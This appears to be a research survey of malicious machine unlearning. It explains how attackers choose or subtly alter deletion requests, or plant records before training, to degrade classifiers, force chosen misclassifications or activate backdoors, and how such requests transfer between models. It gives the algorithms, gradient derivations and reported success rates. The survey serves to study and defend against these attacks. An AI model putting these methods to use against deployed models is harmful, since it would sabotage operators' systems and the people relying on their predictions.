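# Malicious Machine Unlearning Requests and Their Transfer Between Models

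## Deletion requests, unlearning methods and what an attacker can see

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, because a model can memorise pieces of its training data and later reproduce them, and deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on the model. Unlearning also gives outsiders a way to change a model they do not own. In a malicious unlearning request, an attacker chooses or alters the data to be deleted so that the model gets worse when the operator complies. The attacker does not always need access to the target model, because a request prepared on one model sometimes damages another, an effect known as transfer.

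The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let individuals ask organisations to erase their personal data. In *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025) interpret this right as covering a model's weights as well as the stored records. But in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) treat its application to weights as still under study.

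### From a request to an updated model

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on photographs from many people and offers it as an online service. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three roles in such a service: contributors supply training data, requesters may ask for deletion, and users send the model inputs and receive predictions. One person can hold all three roles, and someone who withdraws their own photographs is both a contributor and a requester.

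Now a contributor sends the company an unlearning request, asking it to remove the influence of 100 photographs. Those photographs form the forget set, and the training data that nobody has asked to remove form the retain set. The company runs an unlearning algorithm, which takes the current model and the forget set (often the retain set too) and produces new weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. It then replaces the old model with the new one, either immediately or after collecting several requests into a batch. Every user then receives predictions from the new model, including those who made no request. When the requester is an attacker, the deployed model is called the target model.

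Unlearning algorithms are designed for forget sets that are part of the training set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had rarely asked what happens when the forget set is not. A requester might send a picture that the company never used, or a copy of a training picture with slightly different pixels. Many algorithms will process either one unless the operator verifies the request first.

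### Exact unlearning

The simplest way to honour a deletion request is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. This is exact unlearning, the standard against which researchers judge other methods. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define unlearning as exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the forget set. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, add that one can compare the distributions of either the weights or the outputs. The choice matters because some rearrangements of a neural network's weights leave all its outputs unchanged.

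Full retraining takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount with SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training. The operator splits the training data into shards and trains one model on each, so each record influences only one model. When someone asks for a record's deletion, the operator retrains only the affected model. Each model also trains on its shard in slices, added one at a time, and the operator saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the deleted record was added. The shard models vote on each prediction, which suits classification but not every task. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), whose models estimate the answers to sum and count queries, adds the shard models' answers together instead.

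SISA's speed-up over full retraining depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it processed 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 4.63 times as fast. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it processed 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, it processed 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about 2 points.

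The savings also disappear as requests accumulate. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues calculated in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) that deleting as few as 150 records is enough to affect all 20 shards. If records are assigned to shards at random, the probability that a given shard contains none of the 150 is 0.95 to the power 150, or about 0.0005, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shards is unaffected is roughly 1%.

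In exact unlearning, the operator uses a deletion request only to identify which records to drop, so the request's content has no other effect on the new weights. If an attacker submits a photograph with altered pixels, the operator either finds the original and drops it or finds nothing to drop. The attacker can still choose which genuine records to have deleted, and exact unlearning will reproduce the result of training without them, even if that result is poor.

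### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining without the deleted data. Some methods come with a certificate, a proof that the probability of producing a model in any given set differs from the probability under retraining by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ plus a small constant $\delta$. Such proofs exist mainly for linear models and convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Methods for deep neural networks usually have no such guarantee.

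Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest approximate method and one of the most common targets in research on attacks. A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are, and the gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training steps against the gradient. GA steps along it, using the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

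Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the forget set, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so the formula does not define a stopping point. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the operator passes through the forget set once, in batches of 128 images, so a request to delete 100 images takes a single step.

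Raising the loss on the forget set can also raise it on other data, so many versions of GA add a term for the retain set. One version minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Another replaces $L_{\text{retain}}$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities on the retain set have moved from the old model's.

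GA is popular, but it does not always forget well. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested it as "negative gradient" in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. After they used it to forget 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the model still classified all 100 correctly, whereas a retrained model got 19.3% of them wrong. When they used it to forget a whole class, the error on that class reached 100%, as it does with retraining, but the model relearned the class quickly, which suggests that much of the information was still in the weights.

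The first-order method of Warnecke and colleagues makes one closed-form update. It allows for corrections as well as deletions, so it takes a set of original records $Z$ and a set of corrected records $\tilde{Z}$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \tau \left( G(\tilde{Z}) - G(Z) \right)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the current weights and $\tau$ is an "unlearning rate" that the operator has to tune. $G$ sums the loss gradients of a set of records, each computed at the current weights. For a plain deletion, $\tilde{Z}$ is empty and the update becomes $\theta^* + \tau \, G(Z)$, which has the same form as one step of GA. For a correction, such as removing a home address from a set of emails, the contents of both $Z$ and $\tilde{Z}$ affect the outcome.

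Five other methods appear often in work on attacks:

- The second-order update, also by Warnecke and colleagues, replaces the rate $\tau$ with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.
- Unrolling SGD, the method of Thudi and colleagues, cancels a record's approximate contribution to training by adding its gradient, computed at the initial weights and scaled by the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size, to the final weights.
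- Fisher forgetting, by Golatkar and colleagues, adds random noise to the weights, with the most noise on those that matter least for the retain set.
- Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole; in one test in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), deleting a class took 120 seconds, against 441 for retraining.
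- SCRUB trains a "student" copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and to diverge from it on the forget set.

These methods differ in how much the content of a request can affect the model's weights. GA, the first- and second-order updates and unrolling SGD all compute gradients on the submitted records, so the pixels or words in those records help determine the direction of the weight update. The noise in Fisher forgetting depends only on the retain set, so a requester can affect it only by changing which records remain.

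### How far operators use unlearning

In 2026 Cianfarani and Cohen described current unlearning methods as "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". They suggest that individuals may one day be able to request deletion from the weights of a deployed model. In 2024 Huang and colleagues rated the immediate danger from their own attack as low because few organisations had deployed unlearning. The survey by Liu and colleagues reported that year that companies selling machine learning as an online service were working to add unlearning.

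*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) explains part of the delay. Full retraining is often too expensive for large models, and owners frequently no longer have all of the original training data. Approximate methods avoid the expense, but most studies check them against a retrained model, which requires the computation that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary. An operator without a retrained model for comparison will also find it harder to tell the ordinary side effects of a deletion from the effects of an attack.

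The attacks in the research literature thus target experimental systems. They are evidence of what could go wrong in a service that accepts deletion requests, but weak evidence of how often it happens today.

### What an attacker may know

Papers on malicious requests make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. It helps to keep the parts separate:

- Weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how a proposed request would change the model. This is realistic for some targets, since owners sometimes publish their models.
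- Architecture. This is the arrangement of the model's layers. An attacker can know it without knowing the weights, and can then build a similar model.
- Training data. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker holds some of it, as any contributor would. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) also covers an attacker with no prior knowledge of the training data, which it treats as the strictest setting.
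- Unlearning method. Many attacks assume that the attacker knows it. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, defend the assumption on the ground that an operator who discloses the method earns more trust from the people who supply data.
- Outputs before unlearning. The attacker may see only the predicted label, or a probability for every label, or the loss.
- Outputs after unlearning. These tell the attacker whether a request worked, and they can guide the next one.

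Cianfarani and Cohen use the last item to distinguish formally between adaptive and nonadaptive requesters. An adaptive requester sees how earlier deletions changed the model before choosing the next one, while a nonadaptive requester sees only the initial model before choosing the whole sequence. Requesters can be adaptive if a chatbot's operator updates it after every request, but not if a company collects requests during a trial period, processes them together and then publishes the final weights. Cianfarani and Cohen also distinguish individual requesters from collective ones, who pool what they know about the training data, as members of an authors' guild might.

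"White-box" normally means that the attacker has the model's weights, but the survey by Liu and colleagues uses it only for an attacker who also knows the data and the algorithms, and uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge. The meaning of "black-box" varies much more. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023), the attacker submits an input and receives a vector of probabilities, much as an ordinary user would. In the backdoor paper by Liu and colleagues, the attacker can make the same queries but also knows the unlearning method, and trains a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, to imitate the target's answers. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker prepares the request using several surrogate models and alternative unlearning methods, then sends it to the target and relies on the attack transferring.

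The black-box attacker in Huang and colleagues' work doesn't know the model's weights or architecture but can query its loss. Each query returns the loss on the retain set after the operator has unlearned a trial version of the request. It is hard to see how a member of the public could obtain that figure from a real service. A high success rate in this setting is weak evidence of how well an attacker who sees only predictions would do, even though both count as black-box.

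### Planting data first, or using the request alone

In some attacks, the attacker contributes poisoned records before training, together with "mitigation" records that cancel their effect, so the trained model looks normal. The attacker then requests the deletion of the mitigation records, which leaves a model equivalent to one trained on the clean and the poisoned data. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a certain trigger, such as a faint pattern, but otherwise lets it work properly. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack without mitigation records. The attacker spreads a weak trigger over several classes, leaves the labels correct, and later strengthens the backdoor by requesting the deletion of unaltered records. The paper reports a success rate more than 32%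 higher than that of earlier work. Poisoned training records can also increase the operator's computation by forcing the system to retrain in full sooner instead of making updates that need less compute. Checking that the records in a request were in the training set does not stop these attacks, because the attacker requests the deletion of real training records.

Other attacks need only the deletion request. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls them direct attacks, but its description of their data as coming from outside the training set is too narrow, because an attacker can also use genuine training records. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a backdoor without planting any data, by choosing which of the attacker's own genuine records to delete and searching for a matching trigger. In a CIFAR-10 test where the attacker had contributed a tenth of the training data, the trigger produced the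 attacker's chosen label 72.3% of the time after deletion with the first-order method, compared with 1.8% when the deleted records were chosen at random. The success rate was 64.7% with the second-order method and 58.1% with unrolling SGD.

A selection attack picks among genuine records and alters none of them. A perturbation attack submits altered records, or asks for the removal of altered parts of records. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey that shares its title with the SISA paper, describes an example in which the attacker mixes material from an unrelated task into the forget set. The operator then removes more than the request should have covered, which is called over-unlearning. The survey separates this from data poisoning because the attack targets approximate unlearning. Honest deletions can also reduce accuracy, so researchers compare the damage from an attack with that from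 an ordinary request of the same size. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two, in percentage points. Attackers may instead target the model's confidence, its fairness (the gap in error rates between groups of people) or the facts that a language model can recall.

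## How a harmful request is built when the model is known

An attacker who has a model's weights can test a harmful request privately before submitting it. They run the operator's unlearning algorithm on a copy of the model, measure the damage and revise the request. The operator sees only the final version. There are too many possible requests to try each one, so research on white-box attacks mostly concerns how to search them efficiently.

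### The two-level problem

The search has two levels, and researchers call it a bilevel optimisation problem:

$$\max_{F} \; J(\theta_F) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_F = U(\theta^*, F, R)$$

At the inner level, the unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the current weights $\theta^*$, the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$, and produces new weights $\theta_F$. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the forget set that maximizes $J$, a measure of harm. The attacker can affect the weights only through $F$.

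The choice of $J$ determines the kind of attack. To degrade the model overall, an attacker can set $J$ to the new model's average loss on the retain set. For a narrower attack, $J$ can be the new model's loss on a single class, or the score it gives to a chosen wrong label for a chosen image.

The inner level largely determines how much compute a rehearsal takes. If the operator retrains from scratch, the attacker has to retrain for every draft of the request. GA and the first-order update need only one or a few gradient computations. Operators are drawn to approximate unlearning because it takes little compute, and attacking it takes less compute for the same reason.

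### Choosing genuine records

In a selection attack, the attacker decides for each available record whether to request its deletion. An attacker who holds 1,000 records and wants ten of them deleted has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible requests. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), represented the decision for each record $p$ as a weight $\omega_p$, equal to 1 if the request includes the record and 0 if not.

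Gradients are no help with weights of this kind, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and a 0-or-1 weight has no small changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore let each weight take any value from 0 to 1 during the search and passed it through an S-shaped curve:

$$s(\omega_p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(2\omega_p - 1)}}$$

The number $\varphi$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $\varphi = 10$, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.12 and a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.88, so most records end up close to a clear yes or no. For the second-order update, the simulated deletion is then

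$$\theta_F = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_p s(\omega_p) \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_p; \theta^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\ell(z_p; \theta^*)$ is the loss on record $z_p$. Every part of this formula changes smoothly with the weights $\omega_p$, so the attacker can follow the gradient of $J$. Nobody can ask an operator to delete 60% of a record, so at the end the attacker requests the records whose weights are at least 0.5 and leaves the others alone. A steep curve reduces the error from this rounding, but it also flattens the gradient for weights far from 0.5, which slows the search.

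The inverse Hessian makes the method computationally demanding for large models. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged that it required too much computation for language models. They kept the fractional weights but chose records by comparing gradient directions.

### Altering records

In a perturbation attack, the attacker fixes the list of records and changes their contents. Pixels already vary almost continuously, so the attacker can use gradients without any relaxation. The usual restriction is a limit on the size of the change, since an operator might notice a badly distorted picture. Qian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2023), replaced each image $x_p$ with $x_p - \delta_p$ and required that

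$$\lVert \delta_p \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Their usual limit was 8/255. Each colour value in an ordinary digital image has 256 possible levels, so the attacker could move it by at most eight. After every step of the search, the algorithm moves any value that has crossed the limit back to it.

A model with a single weight shows why alteration can do more damage than an ordinary deletion. Let the model be $f(x) = wx$ with $w = 1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. The retain set contains one record, $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$, whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1.2)^2 = 0.02$. The operator unlearns with one GA step of size 1, which adds the gradient $(wx - y)x$ of the submitted record to $w$.

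| Record submitted for deletion | Gradient | New $w$ | Loss on the retained record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1), genuine | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| (0.9, 1.1), altered by 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 0.072 |
| (0.5, 1.1), altered by 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.125 |

Deleting the genuine record already more than doubles the retained loss, because that record is similar to the retained one and GA moves the model away from both. Changing $x$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the model's error on the submitted record from 0.1 to 0.6, so the gradient triples even though $x$ has halved. The label is unchanged, and the operator has run the algorithm as designed.

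### Differentiating through the unlearning step

With one number to adjust, an attacker could find a harmful value by trial and error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a request to delete 100 images has 307,200. Huang and colleagues calculate how to adjust all of them at once. Their white-box algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with genuine training images and their correct labels.
2. Run the unlearning algorithm on a copy of the model, with these images as the forget set.
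3. Measure the new model's loss on the retain set.
4. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect that loss.
5. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, restore the original weights and return to step 2.

Step 4 requires differentiating through the unlearning update. If the operator takes one GA step with learning rate $\eta$, and $X$ stands for all the pixels in the request, the chain rule gives

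$$\nabla_X J = \eta \left( \frac{\partial \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*, X)}{\partial X} \right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_F)$$

The bracketed expression measures how the pixels affect the weight update, and the last factor measures how the weights affect the retained loss. In the one-weight model at $x = 1$, these are $2wx - y = 0.9$ and $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$. Their product is −0.27, so the attacker should make $x$ smaller. One step of size 1 takes $x$ to 0.73 and the retained loss to 0.11, and a second takes them to about 0.56 and 0.126.

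For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, the matrix in brackets would have more than three trillion entries for 100 CIFAR-10 images. Standard deep-learning software can calculate the product without building the matrix, using a technique called a Hessian-vector product. Meta-learning researchers had already used the same idea to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Huang and colleagues apply it to the inputs, with the weights fixed at the start of each simulation.

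The algorithm searches locally and can miss more harmful requests. In the one-weight model it settles at $x = 0.55$, where the retained loss is 0.126. Submitting $x = 3$ would have moved $w$ to 6.7 and raised the loss to about 15, but the search starts at $x = 1$ and moves away from $3$. A limit on how much the request can be altered would also rule out $x = 3$. Huang and colleagues set no such limit in their main experiments, but the altered images still look much like the originals.

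The attacker also needs data to measure the harm. The algorithm takes the retain set as input, but Huang and colleagues assume the attacker holds only part of the training data. A real attacker would have to estimate the loss on the retain set from whatever records they have.

### Damage to image classifiers

Huang and colleagues attacked two models. One was the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that the organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition had supplied to contestants. The other was a ResNeXt-50, a larger network, trained on ImageNet. For each forget-set size from 10 to 100 they drew five random sets of training images and altered them. They tried attack step sizes up to 5 and up to 5,000 steps, and reported the best combination. The resulting accuracy drops on the retain set, in percentage points, were:

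| Images in the forget set | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, highest | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.68 | 93.73 | 31.98 | 70.56 |
| 20 | 93.23 | 95.12 | 79.63 | 96.37 |
| 50 | 91.92 | 94.37 | 94.79 | 96.81 |
| 100 | 92.39 | 95.45 | 96.68 | 96.88 |

Ordinary requests of the same sizes did little harm. After an ordinary deletion of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the model classified 99.36% of the retain set and 88.29% of the test set correctly. Huang and colleagues report that the most damaging white-box attacks reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

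The attack was much less reliable with ten images on ImageNet. The mean drop was about 32 points, and the standard deviation across the five sets was 26.79 points. With 20 images the standard deviation was still 21.25, but it fell to 2.07 with 50 and 0.26 with 100. Huang and colleagues think the unlearning algorithm itself is more sensitive when the forget set is small. An attacker with the weights can partly compensate by testing several starting sets and sending the most harmful result, so the highest drop matters as well as the mean. Five sets are too few to estimate how often a starting set produces a weak attack.

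The attack needed modest computing power. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, 1,000 steps took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 at every forget-set size. For ImageNet, they took about 13 minutes with ten images and 29 minutes with 100. Searching for the best step size multiplies these times, but the attacker does this before contacting the operator.

Adding a term for the retain set to GA did not help. Across both datasets and all four sizes, the highest drops were between 89 and 97 points with the version that also lowers the loss on the retain set, and between 91 and 97 points with the Kullback–Leibler version. This is probably because the operator takes only one step for requests of this size, starting from the original weights. The new and old models are identical at that point, so their divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient, which means the term can restrain only later steps.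 The ordinary retain loss has a similar weakness because training has already made its gradient small.

Huang and colleagues also used the method to target one CIFAR-10 class at a time. They calculated the harm from examples of that class alone and kept the accuracy drop on the other classes below 10 points. The attack greatly reduced accuracy on whichever class they targeted. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could miss much of this damage, since each class makes up a tenth of the test set.

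### A proof for a linear model

To show how a small alteration can destroy a model, Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple linear classifier. It has $n$ training records, each a vector $x$ of $d$ random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that its length is close to 1. A hidden linear rule gives each record a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Training adds up the records, each multiplied by its label:

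$$\hat{h} = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

The model predicts the sign of the inner product $\langle \hat{h}, x \rangle$. To unlearn a record, the operator subtracts $yx$ from $\hat{h}$. When the record is genuine, this gives the same model as retraining without it.

The attacker asks for the deletion of $m$ records but first adds a small vector of length $\varepsilon$ to each, in the direction of $y\hat{h}$. Every subtraction now removes a little of $\hat{h}$ as well as the record. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, the training records are almost perpendicular to one another, so $\hat{h}$ has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$ and $y\langle \hat{h}, x \rangle$ is close to 1 for each of them. After the attack, the same quantity for a retained record is approximately

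$$y \langle \tilde{h}, x \rangle \approx 1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the new model. A negative value means a wrong prediction, so once $m$ exceeds about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ the model misclassifies the whole retain set. With 10,000 training records and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, slightly more than 200 altered records are enough, or about 2% of the data. The attacker needs to know $\hat{h}$ and the records in the request, but nothing about the retain set.

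The theorem shows that an unlearning algorithm can handle every genuine request perfectly and still fail completely when someone alters the request. However, its conditions are far from ordinary practice, because the proof requires $d$ to be larger than $n^2$. For 10,000 records, that means more than 100 million features. With so few records for so many features, the model fits its training data perfectly but cannot predict new data well.

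The theorem also relies on many small changes in the same direction adding up, which is not how the attack worked in the experiments. The operator there averaged the gradients over the forget set, so a larger request did not produce a larger update, and ten images were enough to ruin the CIFAR-10 model. Huang and colleagues suspect that in neural networks a small change to the pixels causes a much larger change in the gradient.

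### Forcing an error on a chosen image

Huang and colleagues mainly tried to damage the whole model. Qian and colleagues had a narrower aim in an earlier paper from 2023, which they describe as the first study of malicious unlearning attacks on deep networks. They tried to make the updated model give a particular wrong answer about a particular image, such as labelling a bird as a dog. Their attacker asks the operator to correct some training images, perhaps claiming that they contain noise, and supplies slightly altered replacements.

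For each chosen image, the algorithm takes the model's highest score for any label other than the attacker's and subtracts the score for the attacker's label. A negative result means the attack has succeeded on that image. Lowering the result past a set level below zero brings no further benefit, so the search can concentrate on images that the model still labels correctly.

With the 8/255 limit and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, corrections to 6% of the training images succeeded about 76% of the time under the first-order method and 79% under unrolling SGD. The rate was 87% under amnesiac unlearning, in which the operator stores the weight changes produced by training batches and later subtracts the changes produced by batches containing the deleted data. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on the first-order method or unrolling SGD, but under amnesiac unlearning it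 succeeded 36.5% of the time when the request covered 10% of the images.

The attack also worked on SISA, which retrains models on their shards. Retraining does not protect against altered content here because the operator accepts replacements as well as deletions, so the retrained model learns from whatever the attacker supplied. Qian and colleagues used five shards. When the attacker altered records in three of them, enough to win the vote, the success rate was 75% with 6% of the training images and 97.5% with 10%. When the attacker altered records in all five, it reached 100% with 8%.

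Six percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 3,000 images, which is a lot to change to cause one wrong answer. Huang and colleagues needed far fewer, but they set no limit on the alterations and attacked a different update, so the two results do not show which goal is harder to reach. Qian and colleagues' success rate rose as they relaxed the limit from 4/255 to 32/255. On 50 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their attack succeeded 62.5% of the time when they altered 8% of the images with a limit of 16/255.

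Larger requests can make the attack easier to notice by lowering test accuracy. On Dogfish, a small set of dog and fish pictures, corrections to 4% of the training data succeeded 65% of the time under the first-order method and left test accuracy at 88.6%. With 8% of the data, success rose to 97.5% but test accuracy fell to 77.2%.

To support the experiments, Qian and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the attack can change the gradient of the training loss under the second-order update. The bound grows with the square of both the alteration limit and the number of altered records, so they conclude that larger alterations make models less robust. But an upper bound only limits the greatest possible change, so the evidence that larger alterations do more harm comes from the experiments.

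### Selecting records, all at once or in sequence

Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the image attack, asked whether an attacker could force similar errors without altering any data. In their static attack, the attacker sends a single request to delete genuine records, chosen with the fractional weights described above. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to the target. The Diabetes dataset contains 70,692 health-survey responses.

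| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random records | Diabetes, chosen records | CIFAR-10, random records | CIFAR-10, chosen records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| Amnesiac | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |
| SISA | 47% | 74% | 13% | 67% |

The choice of records matters, since deleting random ones rarely worked with the approximate methods. The evidence is weaker for SISA on Diabetes, where random deletions already changed the target's label 47% of the time. The optimised request raised that rate by 27 percentage points, compared with at least 90 for the other methods.

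A request aimed at one example often affected similar ones. Zhao and colleagues grouped test examples that the network represented similarly and applied the same request to the whole group. With groups of 50, the success rate remained 100% on Diabetes under unrolling SGD and was 85% on CIFAR-10 under amnesiac unlearning. Deletions were also more effective when they came from clusters with few similar records. If a training set contains many near-copies of a deleted record, the remaining copies can make up for its loss.

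For some models there is a limit to what deletion can do. Suppose that the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least $M$, and that its gradient never exceeds $L$. Zhao and colleagues show that retraining without the forget set $F$ then moves the best weights by at most

$$\frac{2L}{M} \cdot \frac{|F|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set. Deleting 1% of the records can therefore move the weights by no more than $0.02L/M$. Deep networks do not satisfy these conditions. Even where the limit applies, a small movement can change the answer for an example that was already close to the boundary between two classes, so a targeted attack may succeed without much effect on overall accuracy.

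In the second part of the paper, requests arrive one after another. The attacker owns no training data but can tamper with incoming requests by adding small changes to new records or turning a deletion into a modification. This requires the attacker to sit between the users and the unlearning algorithm, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to submit one's own requests. The attacker must decide what to do with each request when it arrives and cannot change that decision later.

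Zhao and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in stages. At each stage, the attacker sees the current weights and the incoming request, then decides whether and how to interfere. The attacker aims to bring the model close to a set of target weights, prepared beforehand with the static attack, while interfering as rarely as possible. A neural network learns when and how to interfere through reinforcement learning, and uses past requests to estimate what later ones will look like.

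They tested this on sequences of 300 additions, deletions and modifications under the first-order method. The data were synthetic records, census records and images of handwritten 1s and 7s. On all three, the distance between the model's weights and the target weights fell steadily, whereas random tampering barely reduced it. The learned policy attacked only some of the requests but came close to the result of attacking all of them. The experiment measured distance between weights rather than wrong predictions, so it provides less direct evidence of harm than the static results.

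Most other attacks are designed for an operator who processes the malicious request alone. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) objects that a large service would mix it with honest requests, which might strengthen the attack or disrupt it, but does not test this. Either can happen in the one-weight model. Suppose the altered record (0.5, 1.1) arrives together with an honest request to delete (1, 1.1). If the operator averages the two gradients, $w$ moves to 0.8 and the retained loss is 0.08, compared with 0.125 for the attack alone. If the operator adds them, $w$ moves to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.18.

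### Choosing the target after training

In earlier attacks that plant data before training, attackers had to know the target when they prepared the planted records. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dynamic delayed poisoning attack (DDPA), which lets attackers choose the target when they request the deletion.

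The attacker contributes several groups of records. Each group pushes the trained weights in a different direction, and deleting it removes that push. To reach a chosen set of harmful weights, the attacker requests the deletion of the groups whose combined removal moves the model there. They can later request the deletion of other groups to aim at a new target, until the planted records run out.

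Zhou and colleagues try to design groups whose effects on the weights form the corners of a large regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions, so that the attacker can push the weights in many different directions. They also centre the groups on records where the loss is nearly convex, because the effect of unlearning is easier to predict there. The attacker does not need anyone else's training data but must know the model's architecture, its training process and its weights at the time of the request.

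Zhou and colleagues compared DDPA with nine earlier attacks under five unlearning methods. They used two image classifiers and a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, deleting 5% of the training data raised DDPA's success rate from zero to between 88% and 92%. Under the first-order method, DDPA reached 92%, while versions with only the simplex step or only the convexity step reached 81.3% and 80%, so combining the two steps seems to matter.

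How much DDPA improves on earlier attacks is less clear. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 22.74% in success rate on CIFAR-100, but their detailed results for 5% deletion show an average lead of only about 7 points over the nine competing attacks. DDPA beat the selection attack of Zhao and colleagues by 12 points under the first-order method and by 1 to 4 points under the other four methods.

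DDPA has a larger advantage when the attacker does not yet know the target. Zhou and colleagues gave the other methods a list of 5, 10 or 20 possible target classes, so those methods had to divide their planted records among the classes. DDPA's success rate was as high as 88.3%, while the weakest rival's fell to 5.9%. These are the best and worst results, so the typical gap is smaller, but the rivals' rates did fall sharply as the list grew.

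The claim that an attacker can aim at any target needs some caution. The planted groups can reach only a small part of the possible weight settings, because a simplex with $n$ corners extends in only $n - 1$ directions and the networks in these tests have millions of weights. The best evidence for DDPA's flexibility is its success with up to 20 target classes.

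## How a request is built without access to the model

Companies that sell predictions usually keep their models' weights private, so an outsider cannot test a request on a copy of the model. An attacker can instead take the query route, which is to try requests on the target and measure the harm, or the surrogate route, which is to develop a request on a different model and hope it does similar damage to the target.

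### Estimating gradients from measured losses

In the white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the retained loss. Without them, the attacker can estimate the same gradient from pairs of measurements. Let $g(X)$ be the loss on the retain set after the operator has unlearned the images $X$. Huang and colleagues draw a random noise pattern $\Delta$ of length 1, measure $g$ once with the pattern added to the images and once with it subtracted, and compute

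$$\hat{\nabla} g = \frac{g(X + \Delta) - g(X - \Delta)}{2} \, \Delta$$

If adding the pattern does more harm than subtracting it, the estimate points along $\Delta$. Otherwise, it points the opposite way. The attacker moves the images a step in the estimated direction and draws a new pattern. The algorithm can also develop up to three versions of the noise at the same time and keep those that produce the highest loss.

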